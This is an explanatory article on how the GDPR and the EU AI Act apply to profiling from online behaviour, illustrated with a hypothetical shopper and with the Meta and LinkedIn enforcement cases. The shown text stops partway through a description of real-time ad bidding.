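# How the GDPR and the EU AI Act govern profiling based on online behaviour

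## Online profiling and the two laws that apply to it

Online profiling is the automated use of records of what people do online to infer what they are like or predict what they will do next. Shops, social networks, advertisers and lenders do this, and companies that run AI chatbots have begun to. They use behavioural data, such as pages viewed, clicks, viewing time, purchases, searches and messages typed to a chatbot, to estimate people's interests, income, health or political leanings. Based on these estimates, they choose what to show each person, what offer to make, and sometimes whether to deal with the person at all.

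Two European Union laws can apply to the same profile. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), has applied since May 2018 and protects the person whose data a company uses. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems much as other EU laws regulate toys or medical devices, with duties for those who make and use the systems, and it bans some uses. Both laws bind companies directly in every member state and can also apply to companies elsewhere. The GDPR covers a foreign company that monitors the behaviour of people in the Union. The AI Act covers a foreign company that places an AI system on the Union market, or whose system produces output used there.

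### One shopper's clicks

Suppose a woman in Lyon visits an online shop. She looks at running shoes for four minutes, then at a blood glucose meter, and leaves without buying anything or logging in.

The shop begins by collecting data. A script on its pages records which products she opened, for how long, on what device and from roughly which place. The shop then stores this record under an identifier, typically a number that it places in a small file on her device, a cookie. She has given no name, but the GDPR applies all the same. Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and lists an online identifier among the things that can make a person identifiable. The whole point of the number is to let the shop recognise her when she comes back. Collecting and storing both count as "processing", the GDPR's term for almost anything a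 company can do with data. (The cookie also brings in an older law, Directive 2002/58/EC on privacy in electronic communications, which in most cases requires her consent before the shop places it.)

The shop's software then compares her record with those of earlier visitors and infers that she runs and probably has diabetes. This is profiling, which Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, in particular to analyse or predict such things as health, economic situation, work performance, interests, behaviour or movements. A log of visits that the shop keeps only to detect break-ins is processing but not profiling, because it involves no evaluation of the visitors. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, uses the same definition. Its *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?* describes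 profiling more plainly as analysing someone's personality, behaviour, interests and habits to make predictions or decisions about them.

The software uses these inferences to calculate a score, for example a 7 percent chance that she will buy within a week and a 19 percent chance if she receives a discount. It then personalises what she sees. When she returns two days later, the shop puts sports gear at the top of the page and offers her a voucher that a visitor with a higher score does not see.

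The shop uses personal data at all five steps, but an AI system operates only at the last three (inference, score and output), and not in every shop. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, reproduces Article 3(1), which defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations, content or decisions that can affect physical or virtual environments. In the example, the score is a prediction, the order of the page is a recommendation and the voucher is a decision.

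Software counts as an AI system under the Act only if it "infers" how to produce its outputs. Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written solely by people. If an employee wrote the instruction "show running gear to anyone who has opened two pairs of running shoes", the shop still profiles its visitors and the GDPR still applies, but the shop probably runs no AI system. Some cases are less clear, and the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) advise assessing each system on its own characteristics rather than applying the definition mechanically. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can settle what the definition means. Commercial recommendation and advertising systems mostly learn their patterns from data, so there is rarely doubt that they are AI systems.

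A sixth use of data is less visible than the other five. Before the software could infer anything about the woman in Lyon, its makers had to train it on other shoppers' records. The GDPR applies to that training from the first record. The AI Act mostly does not, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

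### Who bears the duties

The GDPR puts its main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to use personal data. In the example, the shop is the controller. A hosting company that stores the records on the shop's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties.

The AI Act instead distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If the shop licenses its recommendation software from a specialist firm, that firm is the provider and the shop is the deployer. If the shop's own engineers wrote the software, the shop is both, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

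The roles in the GDPR and the AI Act do not correspond exactly. A deployer that profiles its customers is nearly always a controller too. A provider may never handle the customers' data, in which case it has no GDPR duties towards them, but it will have been a controller for any personal data it used to train the system. The woman in Lyon is a "data subject" under the GDPR and an "affected person" under the AI Act.

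### What the GDPR requires of a profile

A controller needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. Article 6 lists six:

- the person's consent
- necessity for a contract with the person
- necessity for meeting a legal obligation
- necessity for protecting someone's vital interests
- necessity for a public task
- necessity for the legitimate interests of the controller or someone else, unless the person's own interests and rights outweigh them

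Under the GDPR, a sales contract gives an online shop a legal basis for using a customer's address to deliver a parcel. It is much harder to argue that the shop needs to estimate whether the customer has diabetes in order to sell shoes, so a company that profiles for commercial reasons usually relies on consent or legitimate interests. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give.

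A controller with a legal basis must still follow the general principles in Article 5, two of which are especially relevant to profiling. Purpose limitation means that a company must collect data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. If the shop wants to reuse delivery addresses to estimate its customers' incomes, it must consider, among other things, how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, how it obtained the data and how the reuse could affect customers. Data minimisation means holding only the data necessary for the purpose. This is hard to reconcile with a business that collects every click because it does not yet know which ones will predict something. Article 5(2) also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies with these principles.

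Stricter rules apply when a shop's software infers something about a visitor's health, for example because they looked at a glucose meter. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of data that reveals health, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and similar matters unless an exception applies. For a shop, the realistic exception is explicit consent. A shop can therefore have a legal basis for profiling someone's taste in shoes but not for estimating their health from the same visit.

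When the shop collects the woman's data, it must also tell her the purpose and legal basis for using it. She can demand a copy, have mistakes corrected, object to the use of her data and in many cases have it erased. The shop normally has one month to respond. Article 22 restricts decisions that a company takes by automated means alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of a credit application. A 10 percent voucher is unlikely to have such an effect. As IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the GDPR* explains, the article gives people no general right to avoid profiling.

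### The levels of the AI Act

The AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's legal basis. Most of its duties depend on what a system is for, and they fall into levels.

The AI Act's strictest rules are the prohibitions in Article 5, which include bans on certain kinds of harmful manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and some forms of social scoring. Adding safeguards or paperwork does not make these practices lawful.

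The next level is high-risk systems. Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are products or safety components of products, where EU product law already requires an outside body to assess the product, as with lifts and medical devices. Article 6(2) covers systems whose purpose is listed in Annex III, in areas such as recruitment, education, credit, law enforcement and biometrics. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use training data of adequate quality, document the system, make human oversight possible, and show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. Deployers have fewer duties. Profiling does not by itself make a system high-risk, but a system with an Annex III purpose that profiles people cannot use the exemption that Article 6(3) offers to systems of minor importance.

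Article 50 contains the transparency duties. Providers of chatbots must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, providers of generative systems must mark the systems' output, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems, so the risk levels can overlap. General-purpose AI models, the large models on which many chatbots run, have separate rules.

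The AI Act imposes almost no duties on other AI systems. Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The EU softened this requirement in 2026, so companies need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The Act also encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

The Lyon shop's recommendation software belongs in this last group, because ranking shoes is not an Annex III purpose and an ordinary product page contains neither a chatbot nor synthetic content. Unless the personalisation becomes a prohibited practice, the AI Act gives the woman almost no protection, and she relies on the GDPR instead. The same is true of much of the profiling that people meet every day. The AI Act offers more protection when the same technique is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants.

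### How the two laws fit together

A system that complies with the AI Act can still be unlawful to use. Under Recital 63 of the Act, a system's high-risk classification does not mean that its use is lawful under other EU or national law, including data protection law. The Act also provides no legal ground for using personal data unless one of its provisions specifically does so. A lender with a well-documented, accurate and properly supervised scoring system therefore still needs a legal basis for using each applicant's data. It may also breach the purpose limitation principle if the data came from a source applicants would not expect.

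Recitals explain a law but do not bind by themselves. The binding rule is Article 2(7) of the AI Act, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, reworded without changing its substance. Under this rule, EU data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the AI Act, and the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. Likewise, a customer's consent to the use of her data does not release a provider from the Act's high-risk requirements, and it generally does not lift a prohibition.

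Article 2(7) makes two exceptions, Articles 59 and 4a. Article 59 concerns regulatory sandboxes, supervised test environments where developers may, under certain conditions, reuse personal data for certain systems in the public interest. Article 4a, which the omnibus inserted, is more relevant to profiling. It allows companies to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias in AI systems, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. It extends an older provision, which covered only providers of high-risk systems, to deployers and to other AI systems and models. According to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and Council restored the "strict necessity" test after the Commission proposed broader wording.

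The company may use sensitive data for this task only if other data, such as synthetic data, would be inadequate. It may not pass the sensitive data on, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. Under this article the Lyon shop could, in principle, use health data to check whether its software treats people with diabetes worse than others, but not to sell them more.

The two laws are easier to reconcile on paperwork. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written risk analysis, before high-risk uses of data. The AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The amended Article 27(4) lets a deployer refer to or copy the relevant parts of its DPIA in its FRIA, but the deployer must still cover whatever the DPIA leaves out.

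### The AI omnibus and the timetable

The AI Act takes effect in stages, and the duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By late 2025 it was clear that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance, and the national authorities that would supervise those companies, would not be ready in time. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, opened the procedure for a delay. On the same day the Commission proposed the data omnibus, a separate amendment of the GDPR and the cookie rules, which is still under negotiation.

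From then on the legislators were working against a deadline, because the old date would stand without a new law. They had expected a deal in late April 2026, but according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* they still disagreed about Annex I, the list of regulated products. The Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) records that the member states' representatives confirmed a compromise on 13 May. The European Parliament (2026) adopted it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

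Its Article 1(40) rewrites the Act's own calendar, Article 113. With the amendments in place, the dates that matter for profiling are these:

- **2 February 2025:** the prohibitions in Article 5 began to apply, along with the definitions and the literacy duty. Two new prohibitions, on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material, followed on 2 December 2026.
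- **2 August 2026:** this is the Act's general date of application, and it covers most of the transparency duties in Article 50. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output.
- **2 December 2027:** the high-risk duties begin for Annex III systems, sixteen months later than planned.
- **2 August 2028:** the same duties begin for systems that are high-risk because of product law, a year later than planned.

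*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, stresses that the delay did not change when the Article 50 duties start. The start date of the prohibitions did not change either. But the part of the Act that would matter most for profiling in recruitment or lending is still a year away.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. This rule applies to a type and model rather than to each copy, so a provider that lawfully sold one copy before that date may keep selling identical copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could stay outside the high-risk rules for years, although the GDPR covers the same system from its first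 day.

### The two laws side by side

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | Use of personal data, with or without AI | AI systems and general-purpose AI models, with or without personal data |
| Who must comply | Controllers and, to a lesser extent, processors | Providers and deployers; also importers, distributors and some product manufacturers |
| What triggers duties | Any processing of personal data; stricter rules for special categories and solely automated decisions | Mainly the system's purpose or function: prohibited practice, regulated product, Annex III use or Article 50 case |
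| Rights of the individual | Information, access, correction, erasure, objection, limits on solely automated decisions; complaint, court action and compensation | Complaint to a market surveillance authority; explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems |
| Maximum fines | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover; €10 million or 2% for breaches of duties such as the DPIA | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches; €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information |

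Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the consolidated text, lists the AI Act's maximum fines and individual rights. Under both laws, the maximum fine is normally a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms. The omnibus extended this relief to somewhat larger companies, except for prohibited practices.

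The AI Act only partly deserves its reputation as the harsher law, which comes from its maximum fine of 7 percent of turnover. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million under the AI Act for a prohibited practice, and up to €300 million for a breach of the high-risk duties. Under the GDPR, the same company could be fined up to €400 million for using personal data without a legal basis. The people affected can also claim compensation for damage, including non-financial damage, under the GDPR but not under the AI Act.

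## Meta's advertising profiles and the search for a legal basis

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has relied on three different legal bases for its advertising profiles since the GDPR began to apply. It started with contract in 2018, switched to legitimate interests in April 2023 and moved to consent in November 2023. Regulators and the Court of Justice rejected the first two, and the dispute about consent continues.

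Meta's system does what the Lyon shop's software does, with far more data. It records what people do on Facebook and Instagram, as well as their visits to the many other websites and apps that contain Meta's cookies or its "Like" and log-in buttons. Meta links this data to each person's account, infers their interests and uses these to choose advertisements. Advertisers pay for this targeting, which finances a service that most users get for free.

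### Advertising as part of the contract

In spring 2018, shortly before the GDPR began to apply, Meta rewrote its terms of service and asked its European users to accept them or stop using the service. Until then it had relied on consent. Meta argued, as BreakingNews.ie reported, that users who accepted the terms entered into a contract. In Meta's view, personalised advertising was part of the service promised in that contract, so the profiling was necessary to perform it. This benefited Meta because users could end the contract only by leaving, whereas they can withdraw consent and keep using the service.

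On the day the GDPR began to apply, two users, one in Austria and one in Belgium, complained that Meta was "forcing" them to consent by making access depend on accepting its new terms. They acted through noyb, a privacy organisation founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. The complaints went to the Irish Data Protection Commission because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin.

The Irish regulator only partly agreed with the complainants. Its draft decisions found that Meta had told users too little about how it used their data, but accepted that the GDPR did not oblige Meta to ask for consent and that contract could in principle cover the advertising. Several other national authorities objected. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, settles such disputes. In December 2022, it decided that Meta could not rely on contract for this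 advertising.

The Data Protection Commission (2023) announced the end of its two inquiries on 4 January 2023. RTÉ's *Facebook and Instagram fined €390m by Irish data watchdog* reported that the Commission fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, and ordered the company to bring its processing into compliance. Meta had three months to do so, according to the Irish law firm William Fry.

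Meta said it would appeal. It argued that Facebook and Instagram are inherently personalised, that advertisements are part of that personalisation, and that the regulators had left companies without clear rules. The last argument has some force, because the regulator that imposed the fines was at first willing to accept Meta's legal basis.

### Why contract and legitimate interests failed

In April 2023 Meta switched to legitimate interests. Users could now object to the profiling, but it continued unless they did. Recital 47 of the GDPR offers some support for this choice, because it says direct marketing may be a legitimate interest. Three months later, the Court of Justice ruled on both legal bases in a German case that began before the Irish fines.

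In February 2019, the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta from combining users' data from different sources without their consent. It considered this an abuse of Meta's dominant position among social networks, partly because the practice broke the GDPR. Meta went to court, and the German judges asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR. The Court of Justice gave its judgment in case C-252/21 on 4 July 2023. *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a page by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), explains that under this ruling a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR when this is necessary to establish an abuse, but it must cooperate with the data protection authorities and may not depart from their decisions.

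The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) allows a company to rely on a contract as its legal basis only if the data use is "objectively indispensable" for something integral to what the contract promises the user. The company must be able to show that it could not deliver the main subject of the contract without that use. It does not matter whether the terms mention the data use or whether it improves the service. If a contract covers several services that work independently, the company must pass the test for each of them.

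The German court had asked about two justifications, personalised content and the seamless use of Meta's services, and the Court doubted both. A company can run a social network without a feed that matches users' interests, even if users may like one. People can also use Facebook without signing up for Meta's other services, so Facebook does not appear to need data from those services. The Court left the final check to the German judges. This part of its reasoning concerned content, not advertisements, but the justification for personalising advertisements is weaker still, since few people join a social network to receive them.

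The law scholar Barczentewicz argues in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* that what counts as "necessary" should depend partly on whether a service is economically viable. On this view, Meta cannot offer a free network without the advertising that pays for it. The Court instead asked what Meta needs to give users what it promised them. The cost to Meta is real, but if Barczentewicz's argument succeeded, almost any profitable use of customers' data would count as necessary for a contract.

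A company that relies on legitimate interests must meet three conditions. It must pursue a legitimate interest and tell users what it is, it must need the data for that interest, and the users' interests and rights must not outweigh it. The Court accepted that advertising can be a legitimate interest, but held that Meta failed the third condition. Users cannot reasonably expect Meta to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent, even though Facebook is free. The Court also found the processing particularly extensive because it covered potentially unlimited data and a large part, if not almost all, of a user's online activity. This could make users feel that their private lives were being continuously watched.

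The Court was more open to some of Meta's other purposes. It accepted network security as a legitimate interest, but left the German court to check whether Meta needs data from outside Facebook for that purpose. It doubted that "product improvement" could justify processing on this scale. The Court decided the balance of interests for personalised advertising itself, rather than leaving it to the German court.

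Commentators disagreed about how far the judgment went. IAPP observed that it cast doubt on whether platforms can personalise advertising on any legal basis other than consent. Barczentewicz described early reports that the Court had ordered Facebook to ask for consent as "somewhat confused". He is formally right, because the Court interpreted the GDPR and did not order Meta to do anything. A platform that built much narrower profiles could also still try to justify them by legitimate interests. But for profiling as extensive as Meta's, consent was the only realistic basis left.

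Meta did not change its practice at once. In July 2023 the Norwegian data protection authority temporarily banned its behavioural advertising in Norway, and from August it fined Meta one million kroner a day for continuing. The authority then asked the EDPB to extend the ban. The EDPB's *Urgent Binding Decision 01/2023 requested by the Norwegian SA* (2023), dated 27 October, concerned advertising based on contract and legitimate interests across the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). It gave the Irish regulator two weeks to take final measures (EDPB, 2023). The Irish regulator imposed the ban on 10 November 2023, but Meta was already switching to consent as its legal basis.

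### Consent or a monthly fee

From November 2023, Meta required its adult users in Europe to consent to personalised advertising, pay for a version of Facebook and Instagram without advertisements, or stop using the services. The subscription cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on a phone, and Meta later charged extra for additional accounts.

Meta based this model on a phrase in the July judgment. The Court found that Facebook's users must be free to refuse data processing that the contract does not require, and that the company must offer them an equivalent alternative without it, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta argued that the Court had expressly recognised subscriptions as a way to obtain valid consent. It also argued that advertising gives people access to its services whatever their income, and that its prices were in line with those of other online subscriptions. Some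 scholars read the judgment similarly. Kuenzler, in *Meta's peculiar acumen*, writes that it enables dominant social media companies to offer a paid version to users who reject the processing of their data.

The Court did not say when a fee is necessary or how much is appropriate, and the data protection authorities of the Netherlands, Norway and Hamburg asked the EDPB for its view. The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay*, adopted on 17 April 2024, covers only large online platforms. It accepts that the judgment does not prohibit consent-or-pay models in principle, but concludes that in most cases a platform cannot obtain valid consent if users' only choice is to pay or accept behavioural advertising.

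The Opinion also notes that "if necessary" is less definite in other languages. The French "le cas échéant" and a similar German expression both mean roughly "where appropriate". The EDPB infers that a platform must assess case by case whether it may charge a fee at all, and only then how much.

### What makes consent free

Under the GDPR, a person consents freely only if they have a genuine choice. The Opinion applies four criteria to large platforms, which must satisfy all of them.

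The person must be able to refuse consent without detriment. Someone who neither consents nor pays loses access, which on a social network can mean losing contact with friends, a parents' group, years of photographs or a following that earns them money. These losses are greater when a platform introduces a fee after years of free service, because users built their connections there without expecting to pay. The EDPB considers detriment likely when a large platform uses this model.

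The platform's power over its users also affects whether their consent is valid. The Court held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but that dominance is an important factor and the company must prove that users consented freely. The EDPB adds that a company can have too much power over its users without being dominant under competition law, depending on whether users see any realistic alternative. Where the imbalance of power is clear, the platform can rely on consent only in exceptional circumstances and must show that refusing has no adverse consequences.

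A company must not make access to its service conditional on consent to data use that the service does not need. It can avoid this by offering an equivalent version without that data use. The company has to provide this version itself, so a rival network with better privacy does not count. The version should have the same functions and quality, except for differences that follow directly from the lack of data. It must leave out the tracking that feeds the advertising as well as the personalised advertisements.

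Finally, people must be able to accept one purpose and refuse another. The Court said that Meta should ask for separate consent to use data from Facebook and data from other websites and apps, since users do not expect it to collect data about them outside Facebook. Otherwise the law presumes that they did not freely consent to the use of the outside data.

The EDPB's main practical suggestion is that platforms also offer a free version without behavioural advertising. This version could show contextual advertisements, such as one for running shoes beside a marathon video, or advertisements on topics that users pick from a list. The Opinion does not oblige platforms to offer it, but calls it a particularly important factor in deciding whether consent is valid. If a platform charges a fee, the fee must not push people into consenting, and the platform must document why it considers the amount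 appropriate. The EDPB worries that data protection, a fundamental right, could become a premium feature for people who can afford it.

CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, objected to the Opinion, warning of a "two-speed" regime with stricter rules for large platforms than for everyone else. IAB Europe (2024), the advertising industry's association, said the Opinion was at odds with the Court's case law. The first objection is weaker. The legal test is the same for a small company, but its users can usually leave more easily. The second is more serious, because the Court mentioned a fee in a case about Facebook, a dominant network, and did not mention a free version without tracking. However, the Court treated the fee as one part of a wider test and left the German court to decide whether the consent was valid.

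Meta challenged the Opinion in the EU's General Court, which dismissed the action as inadmissible in April 2025 because the Opinion has no binding legal effects.

### Sensitive traits that users never disclosed

Even with a user's valid consent, Meta's profiles would still have raised other legal questions. Max Schrems had a separate case before the Austrian courts. BBC's *Meta must limit data for personalised ads* reported his complaint that he had received advertisements aimed at gay people although he had never shared information about his sexuality on Facebook. The Austrian Supreme Court referred questions about data minimisation and sensitive data to the Court of Justice, which ruled in case C-446/21 on 4 October 2024.

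The Court held that data minimisation prevents a social network from using all the personal data it has obtained for targeted advertising without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. This applies to data from the user and from third parties, and to activity on and off the platform. The Court did not set a maximum period, so national courts must decide how long is proportionate, but they cannot allow use for as long as the account exists. This limit applies even if the user has consented.

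Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion in Vienna. Article 9 of the GDPR allows the use of sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", so the Austrian court asked whether his remark allowed Meta to use data about his sexual orientation for advertising. The Court answered that even if he had made that fact public, Meta could not use other data about his sexual orientation, collected from other apps and websites, to target advertisements at him.

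The July 2023 judgment had already explained when browsing data count as sensitive. A visit to a website can reveal a person's health, politics or sexual orientation even if the visitor types nothing there. When Meta collects data about a visit, links them to an account and uses them, Article 9 applies if the data can reveal such information, whether or not the information is correct or Meta was trying to obtain it. A year earlier, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court had held that Article 9 also covers data from which a person's sexual orientation can be deduced.

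If the woman in Lyon looked at the glucose meter because her father has diabetes, the shop's inference about her is wrong, but Article 9 can still apply. It also covers information about other people, such as her father.

The Court also narrowed the exception for public data. Visiting a website does not make the visit public. Clicking "Like" makes the click public only if the user deliberately chose, with full knowledge of the settings, to show it to an unlimited number of people. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

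Like the Lyon shop, Meta would have needed explicit consent for sensitive data even if the Court had accepted its arguments about contract and legitimate interests. It remains unclear how strong the link between a click and a trait must be for the data to count as sensitive. With enough data, software can guess at a person's health from their shopping or their politics from their taste in music, so a very broad reading would make nearly all behavioural data sensitive. The Court said only that visits may reveal such traits "in certain cases", and left national courts to decide when.

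### LinkedIn and three legal bases at once

On 24 October 2024, three weeks after the Schrems judgment, the Irish regulator fined LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, €310 million. The case began with a 2018 complaint from the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. LinkedIn had relied on three legal bases for different parts of its profiling, and the regulator rejected all three.

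| Legal basis | What LinkedIn used it for | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Data about members from third parties, for behavioural analysis and targeted advertising | Members did not give it freely or unambiguously, and the request was not specific or informative enough |
| Legitimate interests | Members' data from LinkedIn itself, for behavioural analysis and targeted advertising; third-party data for analytics | The members' interests and rights outweighed LinkedIn's |
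| Contract | Members' data from LinkedIn itself, for behavioural analysis and targeted advertising | LinkedIn did not need the data to perform its contract with members |

The regulator also found that LinkedIn had breached the principle of fairness and had not properly told members which legal basis it was using. It ordered the company to bring its processing into compliance. LinkedIn said it believed it had complied with the GDPR but would adapt its advertising practices by the deadline.

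The decision matters for Meta because it shows that a platform can drop its fee and still lack valid consent. LinkedIn had not asked members to pay for refusing, but its consent failed on grounds such as what it told people and how it asked them. The decision also shows how the reasoning of July 2023 applies to a different kind of network. Members would be less surprised to be profiled from data they enter on LinkedIn than from records of their visits elsewhere, yet legitimate interests did not cover using the LinkedIn data for targeted advertising either.

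### The Digital Markets Act

By then Meta's subscription model also faced a challenge under a third law. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates, and Meta has had to comply with its obligations since March 2024. Article 5(2) prohibits a gatekeeper from combining personal data from its different services, or using data from third parties for advertising, unless the user has been given a specific choice and has given consent that meets the GDPR's requirements. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a scholarly commentary on the July judgment, calls the German case a direct inspiration for the DMA.

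The DMA is more specific than the GDPR about what users must be able to choose. Its recitals call for a less personalised but equivalent alternative, which may be of lower quality only where that follows directly from the lack of data. The DMA requires a less personalised version, whereas a free version without behavioural advertising is only an important factor under the EDPB's Opinion. The Commission enforces the DMA itself, without depending on the Irish regulator.

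In July 2024, the Commission reached the preliminary view that "pay or consent" breached the DMA because it offered no such alternative and did not let users consent freely to the combination of their data (Fortune, 2024). Meta replied that the subscription followed the Court's judgment and complied with the DMA.

Meta nevertheless changed the model in November 2024, cutting the price to €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 on phones. It also let users of the free version choose between fully personalised and "less personalised" advertisements. Meta said it would base the less personalised ones mainly on what a person was looking at in the current session, together with their age, location, gender and interactions with advertisements. People who chose this option would also see advertising breaks that they could not skip for a few seconds.

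The Commission issued its final decision in April 2025 and fined Meta €200 million. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) explains that the decision concerned the two-way choice of November 2023, which the Commission found did not give users the specific choice that the DMA requires. The Commission reserved its decision on the November 2024 version. Meta objected that the Commission was in effect imposing a multibillion-dollar tariff on it while requiring it to offer an inferior service, and that limits on personalised advertising would also hurt European businesses that advertise with it.

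In June 2025 the Commission warned Meta of daily fines because, according to RTÉ, the company had said it would make only limited changes. The dispute eased in December, when the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) acknowledged Meta's commitment to let users choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less data for less personalised ones. The Commission described this as the first time Meta's networks had offered such a choice. Meta had offered less personalised ads since November 2024, so the Commission evidently did not regard the earlier version as an effective choice.

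### The model of January 2026

The consumer organisation BEUC, a long-standing critic of Meta, tested the new screens and reported some improvement in *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (March 2026). Meta had removed a screen that told people they were "all set" after they had chosen between paying and seeing advertisements, although the choice between the two kinds of advertisements was still to come. BEUC thinks it highly likely that most users never reached that later choice, but it inferred this from the design and had no figures on what users did.

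BEUC objects that users still choose between paying and seeing advertisements before they learn that there is a less personalised option. Meta carries over each user's previous setting, which for most people is probably full personalisation. The screens present personalised advertising favourably and warn that the alternative will be "less related to your interests". They do not mention the extent of Meta's tracking, so BEUC doubts that users give informed consent. It also suspects that even the less personalised version uses more data than it needs.

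The advertising breaks again raise the question of what is necessary. Less personalised advertisements presumably earn Meta less, and breaks are one way to make up the loss. BEUC argues that a lack of data does not technically require interruptions, so the breaks deliberately reduce quality in a way the DMA does not allow. According to BEUC, the joint guidelines of the Commission and the EDPB on the DMA and the GDPR state that the alternative should not differ in performance, experience or conditions of access. The guidelines were still a draft when BEUC wrote, and the public consultation on them ended on 4 December 2025, according to EDPB's *DMA and GDPR* (2025).

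When the Commission acknowledged Meta's new model in December 2025, it did not rule that the model is lawful. It planned to collect evidence on how many people choose each option and with what effect. In March 2026 BEUC was still asking the Commission to consider periodic penalty payments, and asking data protection authorities to decide promptly whether Meta's data collection complies with the GDPR. National consumer authorities, coordinated by the French authority, also had an investigation open in early 2026. In September 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice whether a company misleads consumers when it advertises a service as free but exploits their data. The answer could affect Meta's use of the phrase "free of charge" on its screens.

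### The same system under the AI Act

Meta's advertising software is very likely an AI system under the AI Act, and Meta is both its provider and its deployer. These roles bring few duties for general product advertising, because Annex III does not list it. The exceptions depend on the advertisement's purpose and include targeted job advertisements.

The prohibitions in Article 5 hardly affect this kind of advertising either. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities apply only where the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so. Article 5 also bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face, to infer a person's sexual orientation, political opinions or religion. Schrems complained about an inference of this kind, but Meta could draw it from online behaviour without biometric data, so the ban would not have helped him.

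The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act do not require Meta to explain why a particular user sees an advertisement. The Act also does not limit how long Meta may keep a record of a click or which websites it may collect data from. For ordinary product advertising, those limits come almost entirely from the GDPR, and the DMA adds its own rule for gatekeepers.

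## The advertising auction: IAB Europe, Criteo and who is responsible

Meta was clearly responsible for the profiling in its case, because it collected the data, built the profiles and sold the advertising space on its own networks. On most other websites and apps, several companies divide this work and deal with one another through an automated auction, known as real-time bidding, that runs while the page loads. Several of them can be controllers under the GDPR at the same time.

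### From page load to advertisement

Suppose the woman in Lyon opens a local news site two days after she looked at the running shoes. The page has an empty space for an advertisement. The shoe shop has hired an advertising company, which placed its own cookie on her device when she visited the shop. Casaburo (2024), in *Digital Advertising and the GDPR*, describes the auction in simplified form, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining consent management platform*, explains the consent stage that comes before it. Together they give this sequence:

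1. The news page starts to load, along with a consent management platform, the software behind the cookie banner. It asks her whether companies may use her data for advertising, and should block their scripts until she answers.
2. The platform encodes her answer in a consent string, a line of characters. The string records her choice for each of eleven purposes and for each participating company, which it identifies by number. Google's advertising business is number 755.
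3. A supply-side platform, which sells space for the news site, asks an ad exchange to auction the space. The exchange writes a bid request and sends it, with the consent string, to several demand-side platforms, which buy space for advertisers.
4. Each demand-side platform looks up her identifier in its own records. It can also buy more data about her from a data exchange, a company that gathers data from many sources. The platform working for the shoe shop finds her earlier visit.
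5. The demand-side platforms that want to reach her reply with a price.
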